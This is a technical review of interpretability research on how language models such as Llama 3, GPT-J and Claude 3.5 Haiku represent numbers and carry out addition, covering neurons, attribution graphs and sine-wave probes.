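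The formats are hard to tell apart because a tens-digit circle accounts for about 97 percent of the variance in a wave of period 100, so a probe for one will largely succeed on the other. If a hidden state contained only the smooth wave, a circular probe for the tens digit would learn to rotate it back by 16.2°. The numbers 370 to 379 would then lie within 16.2° of the target for 7, and all ten would be read correctly because readings round to the nearest multiple of 36°. But the numbers ending in 0 and 9 would be only 1.8° from being misread. The probe's errors should therefore cluster at those numbers if the model uses a smooth wave, and be spread evenly over the units digits if it uses steps.

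The most direct test would be to measure the angle for each number within a group of ten. Researchers could fit the circle using only multiples of 10, where both accounts predict the same angles, and then project the numbers in between onto it. From 371 to 379, the angle would stay the same if the model uses digit circles and change by 3.6° per number if it uses a smooth wave. Llama 3 would suit this test because it represents each of these numbers as a single token. Nobody seems to have published this measurement.

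Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J represents numbers continuously. They fitted a helix of period 100 to all numbers below 100 except those ending in 3, then projected 3, 13 and so on up to 93 onto it. Each landed roughly where they expected. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95. But 93 could also fall there if the representation of the tens digit changed in steps, because it would then sit with the other numbers in the nineties. To rule this out, they would have had to show that 93 lay between 92 and 94.

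In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) measured distances between number representations in six models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A formula based on the logarithm of the numbers fitted these distances much better with an extra gap at 100. An extra gap at 150, where the tens digit changes, made almost no difference. This doesn't rule out a gap at every change of the tens digit, because the numbers tested around 150 ran from 130 to 170 and so included changes at 140 and 160 too. If each change added a gap, allowing for only the one at 150 would improve the fit very little.

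The choice between a helix and one circle per digit may not matter much for learning addition. Hong and colleagues trained small models with 53 million parameters on text that included sums of numbers up to 999, and pushed the number representations towards one format or the other. Accuracy on new sums, averaged over training, was 88.2 percent with the helix and 84.9 percent with the digit circles.

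## Addition traced through neurons and learned features

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from a formula. Other researchers examined a model's parts, either its own neurons or features that a second network had learned from it, and asked which inputs activate each one. This approach doesn't require guessing how the model represents numbers, and its first results looked more like a collection of rules of thumb than like trigonometry.

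### Neurons that follow simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and answers that form a single token, and kept only the problems that a model solved. They then patched one component at a time with its activation from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If r is the original answer, here 158, and r′ the other one, 38, the effect of a patch is

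E = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

where P is a probability before the patch and P\* the same probability after it. A patch that doubles the probability of 38 and halves that of 158 has an effect of 1.

Nikankin and colleagues found that six attention heads were enough for addition in Llama 3 8B. Three of them were also used for the other operations, and each of those three copies one item (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the equals sign. A linear probe could read the answer at that position from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers searched the MLPs of the later layers, patching one neuron at a time. The 200 most important neurons per layer, about 1.5 percent, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance, for a total of 3,200 neurons per operation across 16 layers.

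For each of these neurons, they plotted the activation for every pair of numbers and used the logit lens to see which number tokens the neuron's output makes more likely. The table shows four examples from Llama 3 8B.

| Layer, neuron | Operation | Responds to | Tokens it favours most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31, 9208 | Addition | Sums in the 250s and nearby | 254, 255, 253, 256, 250 |
| 31, 2919 | Addition | Sums with 6 as the tens digit | 164, 163, 464, 363, 63 |
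| 29, 1647 | Subtraction | Results divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576, 336 |
| 17, 1463 | Addition | Numbers with remainder 2 mod 5 | 2, 542, 792, 979, 372 |

The first three neurons directly make plausible answers more likely. The fourth responds to the input numbers rather than their sum, so it cannot indicate an answer by itself. Nikankin and colleagues think that neurons like the fourth supply information to later ones.

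They called such rules heuristics and sorted them into types: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, two identical inputs, and, for division only, small sets of unrelated results. To test whether a neuron follows a rule that covers k problems, they took the k problems that activate the neuron most and assigned the rule to the neuron if it covered at least 60 percent of them. By this test, 91 percent of the important neurons followed at least one rule.

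That figure is weaker evidence for some rules than for others. The rule "the first number is even" covers about half of all problems, so a neuron with no pattern would already reach about 50 percent. For "the sum ends in 5", it would reach only 10 percent. The list of rules was also long, with 83 different remainders for each input and for the result. The 91 percent therefore shows that most important neurons have a recognisable pattern, but not that each label is the best description of its neuron.

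### Removing the neurons for one rule

The ablations are stronger evidence. Nikankin and colleagues set all neurons with a given rule to zero and tested Llama 3 8B on 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy on the covered problems fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on the other problems fell less. In a second test, they picked neurons for each problem separately, using only the rules that the problem satisfies. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with other rules.

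A single rule has only a moderate effect because several others support the same answer. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of results between 150 and 180, while others raise the scores of results with a particular remainder or last digit. Each adds a little to the score for 158, which becomes the highest only when these contributions are combined.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The final model's heuristics appeared gradually. At every stage, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so the heuristics do not seem to have replaced an earlier method.

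"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Part of its case is that the models make mistakes, which a true algorithm would not. Llama 3 8B solved 97 percent of the additions and 84 percent of the multiplications. The argument from mistakes is weak, because a network that carries out an algorithm with noisy components also makes them. Problems that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, so missing rules did not cause the failures, but the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly lower. A noisy version of the Clock algorithm could fail in the same way.

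GPT-J solved only 23 percent of the additions in this test, compared with the 80.5 percent that Kantamneni and Tegmark measured for numbers below 100. The way it solved those problems may not be typical of how it adds.

### Learning features from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Single neurons can be hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) therefore uses learned features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and the addition experiments in more detail.

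They trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all of Haiku's MLPs. Each of its 30 million features computes a weighted sum of the hidden state at one layer and stays at zero unless the sum exceeds a threshold. When active, a feature contributes to the imitated MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Training minimises

Σ ‖MLP output − imitation‖² + penalty for active features

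The penalty keeps most features at zero, and on average 235 were active for each token. The features approximate Haiku's MLPs with an error of about 22 percent. The researchers do not choose in advance what any feature represents.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining error back and hold the attention weights at their original values. The imitation then produces exactly Haiku's output, and each active feature affects later ones by a fixed amount:

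effect = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

The features and these effects form an attribution graph. An automatic step removes the parts with little influence on the output, and the researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones. The graph cannot show why attention moved information from one token to another, because it is computed with the attention weights held fixed.

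### Two paths from 36 + 59 to 95

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues label the main steps as follows.

| Path | One number | Both numbers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | Near 57 | Near 36 plus near 60 | Near 92 |
| Last digit | Ends in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | Ends in 5 |

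The model combines the paths' results in the last steps. One path gives an approximate sum of 92 and another gives a last digit of 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model gets the right answer though neither path computes the exact sum. A third path, with medium precision, also contributes. The model needs no separate carry step because the approximate sum of 36 and 59 is already in the nineties. Long and short waves in GPT-2 XL split addition in a similar way.

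The features in the middle column work like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why such a step is necessary. A feature that reads only from separate representations of the two inputs has the form

f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + constant

before the threshold. For any such feature,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same terms. A detector for the sum 5 should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But if both terms on the left exceed a positive threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too, and the feature will also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It takes a further layer to combine narrower features, such as one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", into a proper detector for a sum.

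To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed groups of features in Haiku itself, setting each group to the negative of its normal activation. When they did this to the feature for a final 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, while the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for approximate size weakened the size path but not the last-digit path.

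There is therefore good evidence for two separable paths, but weaker evidence for exactly how they produce a digit. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the 98 result. Reversing a feature's activation also puts the model in a state it may never reach in normal use.

### The same features in other contexts

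The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active outside arithmetic prompts, for example just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", Haiku predicted 1998, with the last digit expected from 9 + 9. The original feature is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and of business costs.

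Haiku described a different method when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, including those on the path for approximate size, which Haiku's explanation left out. Haiku was right that 6 + 9 determines the last digit but wrong about how it computed the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process that gave it no access to its own method.

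This example covers one sum in one conversation. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes.

The features could also come from the transcoder rather than from the model it imitates. Work on open models makes this less likely for addition. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the units digit or the tens digit of a sum, much like Haiku's features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that the Llama transcoder features with strong effects on addition closely match individual neurons. Removing these features' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. The paper attributes a second, weaker set of features to the transcoder's training.

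### Neurons for units, tens and hundreds

Haiku's last-digit path suggests that a model may calculate some digits separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues propose that models calculate every digit separately. They looked for separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which all write a three-digit answer as one token.

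The researchers ran the models on 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers without carries and sorted the problems into classes by the two digits added in one column. For the units column, for example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 are in the same class because each adds 7 + 1. They then computed a Fisher score for each neuron, which is high if the neuron's activation differs between classes but varies little within them. The neurons that scored above a threshold formed the group for that column. The groups for the units, tens and hundreds overlapped little.

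In Llama 3 8B, these groups together contained an average of 60 percent of the MLP neurons in a layer, compared with the 1.5 percent that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Patching picks neurons that affect the answer, while a Fisher score picks every neuron whose activation varies with the digits, even if it doesn't affect the answer.

To test whether the groups matter, Baeumel and colleagues took pairs of problems such as 123 + 456 = 579 and 123 + 562 = 685. While the model solved the first problem, they replaced one group's activations with those from the second. Replacing the units group's activations should change the answer from 579 to 575, the tens group's to 589, and the hundreds group's to 679. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to the predicted number.

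| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates are well above the 10 to 15 percent rate at which Levy and Geva produced exact changes by reversing digit circles in Llama 3 8B, although the tasks differ and the new edits replace far more of the network's activity. The predicted number also gained much more probability than any other combination of digits from the two answers.

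However, much of the probability went to numbers other than the predicted answer. When Baeumel and colleagues replaced the units group in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points. The predicted answer gained 31 points and the other six combinations of the two answers' digits gained 18 in total, so about 30 points went to numbers that match none of these combinations.

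A further test used second problems with a carry. For example, the first problem was 347 + 231 = 578 and the second was 347 + 415 = 762, in which 7 + 5 carries into the tens. Replacing the units group in the first problem with the one from the second could give 572, if only the units changed, or 582, if the carry was added too. In Llama 3 8B, answers like 572 gained far more probability. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the units group does not contain the carry and that a separate mechanism probably handles it. Alternatively, the tens neurons may compute the carry directly from the two input numbers, which the edit leaves unchanged. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on an instruction-tuned version of the model and found that information about carries is available in these layers. By layer 19, the probes detected carries in every column almost perfectly.

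The carry test is also relevant to whether models represent the tens in steps or as part of a smooth quantity, which the experiments on GPT-J left open. If Llama combined a rough size with a last digit, as Haiku seems to, it should produce the number closest to 578 that ends in 2, which is 582 rather than 572. It should likewise produce an answer in the next ten up for every pair in which the units digit falls by more than 5. These would be about two in five of the pairs in this test if all suitable digits were equally common. The small gain for answers like 582 is therefore evidence that Llama's tens neurons represent a definite digit. Comparing pairs with large and small changes in the units digit would be a stricter test.

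Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, had a large group for the hundreds, a smaller and short-lived one for the tens, and none for the units. One would expect this pattern if such models look only one column ahead for a carry.

### Rules, digits and waves

Many of the three studies' findings are compatible, though the studies seem to describe different methods. For example, a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules. It would also belong to Baeumel and colleagues' units group, and its activation repeats with period 10.

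Such a neuron is easy to build from a circle. Suppose the hidden state contains the cosine and sine of 36° × s for the sum s. A weighted sum of the two gives cos(36° × (s − 5)), and a simple neuron can compute

max(0, cos(36° × (s − 5)) − 0.9)

For sums that end in 5, the cosine is 1 and the neuron outputs 0.1. For sums that end in 4 or 6, the cosine is 0.81, so the neuron outputs zero, as it does for all other digits. Ten neurons of this kind, each adding the point for its own digit to the hidden state, would produce a circle again. A model can therefore use both circles in its hidden states and rules in its neurons.

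The second neuron in the table, a real example from Llama 3 8B, responds most strongly to 63, 163, 263, 363, 663 and 963, so one can describe it as a detector for a digit pattern or as a narrow peak that repeats every 100. Linear and periodic terms also described the inputs of important neurons in GPT-J fairly well. Feucht and colleagues later found Llama neurons that fall into groups by period.

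In an exploratory look at neurons in Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues found that a neuron's heuristic usually matched its digit group. A neuron that responds to even sums was in the units group, and one that responds to sums from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. They suggest that the heuristics are fragments of digit-wise calculation. This fits remainders mod 2 and 5 well, since they depend only on the units digit, but it fits the subtraction neuron for multiples of 8 less well, because divisibility by 8 depends on all three digits together.

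Some features also lack a simple periodic description. The first neuron in the table responds strongly to numbers in the 250s but not the 350s. Haiku has features for numbers of any length that begin with 9 or with 95, and Ameisen and colleagues say that Fourier terms cannot describe these. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

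Researchers still disagree about whether the parts form one general procedure. In the Clock algorithm, the neurons for a circle together produce the angle of a + b for every pair of inputs. In a bag of heuristics, each rule contributes independently and may have gaps, and Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that stayed inactive for problems their rule covers. But gaps in single neurons don't rule out a general procedure, since other neurons with the same period can fill them. Testing for one requires checking whether the combined output of a whole group is correct for all pairs. A model may also do both. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) suggests that heuristics and exact calculation could coexist in a model that compares measurements.

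### What researchers still have to choose

A transcoder learns its features without labels, and patching ranks neurons without assuming how the model encodes numbers. Researchers add the labels afterwards. Nikankin and colleagues wrote their list of rules after looking at the neurons, and they name this as a limitation, because people tend to notice patterns they already have words for. Ameisen and colleagues labelled Haiku's features by hand. They also grouped them by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried produced all the groups they needed.

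Later projects try to automate this work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features with less human labour, and *ADAG* (2026) generates descriptions of whole groups. For an addition problem with the answer 42, some of *ADAG*'s labels are as specific as "sums near 42", but two groups share the label "correct diverse addition", so the labels don't distinguish them.

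A neuron's label also depends partly on the prompts used to test it. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as equations, word problems and Python code. Many of the important neurons were the same in all three formats. When Llama 3 8B solved an addition as code or as a word problem but failed on the equation, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the equation run corrected more than 97 percent of the failures. Yet only 53.9 percent of the shared addition neurons were labelled with exactly the same types of rule in every format, even though the neurons evidently did the same job each time.

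The choice of prompts also limits what a study can find. Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons using only problems that the models solved, which excludes any neurons that matter mainly when a model answers incorrectly. Baeumel and colleagues used only sums without carries, so their method could not identify neurons that respond specifically to a carry.

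## Probes built from sine waves

The linear probes for log size seldom recovered an exact integer, which suggested that language models store numbers imprecisely. Kadlčík and colleagues suspected that the probes were at fault. They built four new probes, one of them from sine waves, and applied them to the input embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. These models have a single token for each integer from 0 to 999, so there are 1,000 embeddings to probe in each model.

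### Four ways from an embedding to an integer

Two of the probes are regressions. The linear probe computes a weighted sum a · x + b of the embedding x and rounds it to the nearest integer. The log-linear probe computes

exp(a · x + b) − 1

and rounds that. This amounts to estimating the logarithm of n + 1, since 0 itself has no logarithm.

The other two probes give every integer i from 0 to 999 a score and choose the highest:

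score(i) = (W_in x) · (W_out s_i)

Here s_i is a list of values that describes the integer i. In the binary probe, it contains the binary digits of i, so the list for 375 is 0101110111. In the sine-wave probe, it contains sines and cosines of i at many fixed frequencies. The matrix W_in reduces the embedding to 100 values, and W_out converts s_i to 100 values. The score is high if these two 100-value lists point in the same direction. Training adjusts the two matrices but does not change s_i.

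### Reading a number that was not in the training data

An ordinary classifier, which has separate weights for each possible answer, would be useless here because a model has only one embedding for 375. If that embedding is in the training data, the classifier can memorise it, and if it isn't, the classifier never learns weights for 375. The sine-wave probe uses the same two matrices for all integers, so it can apply weights learned from other numbers to the waves at 375 and calculate what the embedding of 375 should look like.

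Suppose a model's embeddings contain circles with periods 10, 100 and 1,000, and that W_in has learned to extract them from numbers other than 375. W_in then maps the embedding of 375 to points at 180°, 270° and 135° on those circles. If W_out places each candidate number on the same circles, each circle adds to the candidate's score the cosine of the angle between the candidate's point and the point for 375.

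| Candidate | Period 10 | Period 100 | Period 1,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 376 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.81 |
| 380 | −1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 385 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 2.81 |
| 475 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 2.81 |

The correct number gets the highest score even though it was not in the probe's training data, provided that its embedding follows the same pattern as the others. The real probe has to learn which waves matter, because its fixed table includes many that may be absent from the embeddings.

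Kadlčík and colleagues divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested the probes on each group after training them on the rest. During training, the two classifiers chose only among the training numbers, but in the test they chose among all 1,000.

The sine-wave probe was the most accurate of the four and was close to perfect for nearly every model. In Llama 3 1B, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, for an accuracy of 99.6 percent. It did poorly only on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings also lacked the regular waves and the few sharp Fourier peaks of the other models. Yet OLMo 2 32B got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong, so a model can add well without this pattern in its embeddings. The later layers of OLMo 2 32B may create the waves, or the model may use another format.

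### Do imprecise embeddings cause arithmetic mistakes?

Kadlčík and colleagues then gave eight of the models addition problems with two numbers from 1 to 499 and subtraction problems with two numbers from 1 to 999. For six models, they checked how many of the model's mistakes involved an input number that the sine-wave probe had misread.

| Model | Wrong additions | With a misread input | Wrong subtractions | With a misread input |
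|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05% | – | 0.37% | – |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Phi 4 15B | 0.00% | – | 0.00% | – |

The paper's abstract calls this a large portion of the errors, which is true at most for OLMo. Even for OLMo, the percentages mean little unless we know what share of all problems contain a misread number. If a probe misread a fifth of a model's numbers, 36 percent of random pairs would include at least one misread number. The percentages tended to be higher for models that the probe read less accurately, as we would expect from chance alone.

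The comparison is possible for Llama 3 1B because the four misread numbers are known. Of these, only 4 can appear as an input in the additions, and it appears in 0.4 percent of pairs. Those pairs account for 4.61 percent of the mistakes, so about 30 percent of additions with 4 as an input went wrong, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. Subtraction shows no such excess. Pairs containing 4, 977 or 999 make up about 0.6 percent of the total but only 0.39 percent of the mistakes.

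An intervention on Llama 3 1B provides more direct evidence. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of the four misread numbers until the frozen probe decoded them correctly. The error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent in additions with one of these numbers as an input or the answer, and from 8.5 to 7.7 percent in multiplications. The irregular embeddings were therefore probably one cause of these mistakes, though most of the errors remained and the researchers call the experiment anecdotal in scale.

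### The dispute with the linear account

Kadlčík and colleagues wrote that their result contradicts the earlier finding that models encode numbers linearly. The two studies measured quite different things.

| | Study of log size | Sine-wave study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaMA-2, Mistral | Llama 3, Phi 4, OLMo 2 |
| Tokens per number | One per digit | One |
| Source of the data | Hidden states in a question | Input embeddings without context |
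| Numbers | 2 to 10 digits | 0 to 999 |
| Target | Logarithm of the number | The integer itself |
| Main scores | Correlation, R², share within 1 percent | Share exactly right |

Different data cannot be the whole explanation, because Kadlčík and colleagues ran the log-linear probe on the same embeddings as the sine-wave probe and it still did worse. It did worse because a regression relies on a single direction, along which neighbouring numbers are very close together. If the numbers from 0 to 999 lie on a line from −1 to 1, each step is 0.002 long. On a circle of period 10 with a radius of 1, neighbouring numbers are 0.62 apart, about 300 times as far, so noise that makes the line useless for exact values would hardly affect the circle.

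A regression can therefore recover a number only roughly from the same embedding that a sine-wave probe reads almost exactly. Both results can hold because an embedding can contain a rough line for size as well as accurate circles, as in the helix model of GPT-J. The new result shows that these models represent numbers more precisely than the regressions suggested. It doesn't show that reading an exact number requires a non-linear probe, since each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the values in the embedding.

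### Other layers, ordinary sentences and other models

An embedding is only the starting point of a model's calculation, so Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) applied sine-wave probes to later layers. Some of these researchers had also worked on the first study. They published the work as *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* and later renamed it *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers and Here's Why You Should Care*.

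To test the probes outside arithmetic prompts, Štefánik and colleagues collected around 700,000 texts, including recipes, word problems, legal documents with dates, and medical diagnostic codes. They replaced the numbers in these texts with random integers from the models' vocabulary so that common numbers would not dominate the data. This must have made some of the quantities unrealistic. They trained a separate probe for each layer of six Llama, OLMo and Phi models and tested each probe on 100 numbers it had not seen.

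In the first version of the paper, probe accuracy exceeded 90 percent in most combinations of model and layer, and 70 percent in all but three. Most of the weaker results came from the first or last layer. Probes trained on these texts also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained only on arithmetic prompts transferred less well to ordinary text. In studies that use only templates like "a + b =", probes may therefore learn directions partly specific to the template.

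A probe trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers too. In three models, probes trained on all layers but one reached 95 to 100 percent accuracy on the omitted layer if it was an intermediate one. Some of this consistency follows from the residual stream, which can carry a number forward even if no component uses it. Štefánik and colleagues probed the components of Llama 3.2 1B separately and found that the attention output largely broke the wave pattern and the MLP then restored much of it. The residual stream did the most to preserve the pattern between layers.

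These models split longer numbers into several tokens. Štefánik and colleagues used a probe for earlier tokens to recover the preceding part of a number from its latest token with 99 percent accuracy, so a hidden state can hold more than the three digits of its own token. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. The tuned lens, a general-purpose tool that translates hidden states into words, recovered much less. It was right only half the time for number tokens two positions back and could not recover any that were further back.

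Štefánik and colleagues compared the number embeddings of eight models to see whether different models arrange numbers alike. They measured the similarity between pairs of numbers within each model, then correlated these similarities across models. Every pair of models agreed more closely on numbers than on 1,000 random tokens they shared. A Fourier transform also showed that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models.

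The researchers chose 63 because it was the highest cut-off that still gave perfect agreement, which exaggerates the result. But chance can't explain the overlap, since two random selections of 63 out of 500 frequencies would share only about eight. Slow trends may account for part of it. Shared frequencies alone would also be weak evidence for a useful number code, because according to *Convergent Evolution*, even a plain count of how often each number occurs has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The accuracy on unseen numbers is more convincing, because a probe can only achieve it if individual numbers have distinguishable embeddings.

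The word "universal" may overstate these results. Štefánik and colleagues excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters because they lacked the hardware, so they left the exception of OLMo 2 32B unresolved. Also, even if two models have similar distances between their representations of numbers, one might not be able to use a hidden state from the other.

### Does the probe find only what it was built to find?

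A probe built from sine waves might find waves in any data. Kadlčík and colleagues tested this by training the probe on random vectors and on real embeddings shuffled so that each number had the wrong one. In both cases, its accuracy on new numbers was 0. The probe also failed on the real embeddings of OLMo 2 32B, a capable model, which is further evidence that it does not find waves everywhere.

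These controls show that the probe works only on embeddings with an orderly pattern, but that pattern need not consist of circles, because enough sine waves can describe almost any orderly pattern. For example, separate codes for the units, tens and hundreds digits are also sums of waves, so the probe could succeed on a model that stores plain decimal digits.

The first study compared the sine-wave probe with only one other classifier, a binary probe. This is a weak comparison because the binary probe has just ten values to describe each number, far fewer than the sine-wave probe, and nobody expected language models to use binary. A probe that describes each number by its three decimal digits, with the same training and test numbers, would be a more informative comparison. If it did equally well, the sine-wave result would not be evidence for waves over digits. Testing the sine-wave probe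 on artificial embeddings with a known format, such as digits or a smooth curve that doesn't repeat, would show which formats it can read.

The choice of test numbers also matters. If 375 is missing from the training data but 374 and 376 are present, a probe may succeed by interpolating between them. Two of the four numbers that the probe misread in Llama 3 1B, 0 and 999, lie at the ends of the range and have only one neighbour, which is consistent with some interpolation. Leaving out a whole block, such as 400 to 499, would be a harder test of whether the probe has learned a rule that repeats.

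To remove one built-in assumption, Štefánik and colleagues designed a second sine-wave probe that learns its own frequencies, amplitudes and phases. It matched or beat the original on most tasks. They also tested whether it could identify each weekday or month after training on all the others. In each of six models, it got six of seven weekdays and 11 of 12 months right, missing only the first item in each list. When the researchers reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December instead of Monday and January. They suspect that the probe cannot detect zero, in which case at least some of its errors come from the probe rather than the model.

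No accuracy score can show whether a model uses the pattern. For this, Štefánik and colleagues ran an experiment on the models' answers. They trained probes to read the correct result of a calculation from each layer, and constructed an artificial hidden state e for every possible answer that the probe would decode as that answer. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they replaced its hidden state h with the mixture

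α h + (1 − α) e

where e was the state for the correct answer. With the best mixture and layer, this corrected up to 30 percent of the errors in multiplication and up to 42 percent in division.

The experiment shows that later layers respond to the pattern the probes read. It doesn't by itself make a model better at arithmetic, because the researchers supplied the right answer. The original sine-wave probe was almost always less effective in this experiment than the new one. A comparison with the average hidden state for each answer would help show whether the waves matter or any typical state for that answer would work.

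They also reported that in Llama 3.2 3B, the probe for at least one layer found the correct result in 26.3 percent of the multiplications and 94.4 percent of the divisions that the model got wrong. These numbers are less informative, because a success in any one of the model's many layers counts. A probe trained on correct results may also do part of the calculation itself.

### Waves as a designed input

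Another way to assess a format is to build it into a network and see what the network can learn. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, did this with sine waves, after four of the five had found such waves in GPT-2 XL. Their Fourier Number Embedding represents any number as one token, with two values per digit: the cosine and sine for a period that is a power of ten. For 375, the periods are 10, 100 and 1,000, and the six values are

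[−1, 0, 0, −1, −0.71, 0.71]

Decimals need shorter periods. The number 4.17 uses circles with periods 10, 1 and 0.1, which give the remainders 4.17, 0.17 and 0.07. The largest circle would be enough in theory, but 4.17 and 4.18 are only 0.36° apart on it, and the shorter periods separate them more widely. Each point lies at a distance of 1 from the centre of its circle, so the list, treated as a vector, has the same length for every number, and the rescaling steps inside a transformer do not destroy the information.

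The output format is slightly different. The network's last hidden state has two values for each digit, which a decoder matches to the closest of the ten points on a digit circle. The input uses smooth waves, in which the circle of period 100 encodes 75 as a single position, while the output uses a separate circle for the 7. The network has to learn to convert the first format into the second.

Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic. With FoNE, a network of 38 million parameters reached 99 percent accuracy at adding six-digit numbers with three decimal places after 6,400 examples. With ordinary tokens for digits or groups of digits, reaching that accuracy took 409,600 examples, 64 times as many. Networks using FoNE also reached 100 percent accuracy on addition, subtraction and multiplication, where the multiplication used whole numbers of up to four digits.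 Networks can thus learn exact arithmetic from sine-wave inputs, at least when they are trained for nothing else.

Multiplication becomes much harder with longer numbers, for reasons that Kreitner and colleagues set out in a proof. To add 37 and 46, a network only has to add their angles, but to multiply them it needs the separate digits:

| Place | Products of digits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 | 42 |
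| Tens | 3 × 6 + 7 × 4 | 46 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 4 | 12 |

Multiplying 37 by 46 digit by digit gives 42 + 460 + 1,200, or 1,702 after carrying. But on a circle of period 100, the position of 37 mixes the 3 with the 7, so the network must first separate the digits, then multiply them in pairs, carry, and convert the result back into waves. Multiplying the angles directly doesn't avoid this work, because the products of the angles mix all the digit products together, and separating them afterwards amplifies rounding errors.

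The network also can't multiply by working on each circle separately. If a circle can reliably distinguish only ten positions, identifying a number from 0 to 999 takes at least three circles. A network that uses fewer can't distinguish some pairs of numbers, such as 375 and 385, even though multiplying them by 7 gives different results (2,625 and 2,695). The last digit of a product of whole numbers is an exception, because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors.

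Kreitner and colleagues also tried putting the logarithm of each number on the circles. Multiplying numbers then means adding angles, but adding numbers no longer follows a simple rule. Their attempts to give a network both versions and let it select between them failed.

Kreitner and colleagues trained small language models on ordinary text and several number tasks, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits. With FoNE, the models learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. Zhou and colleagues' perfect multiplication scores are compatible with this, because separating up to four digits is much easier. With their own format, BitTokens, Kreitner and colleagues got nearly perfect results on all single-step calculations. BitTokens gives the network the 64 binary digits that computers use to store a decimal number, along with those of its reciprocal.

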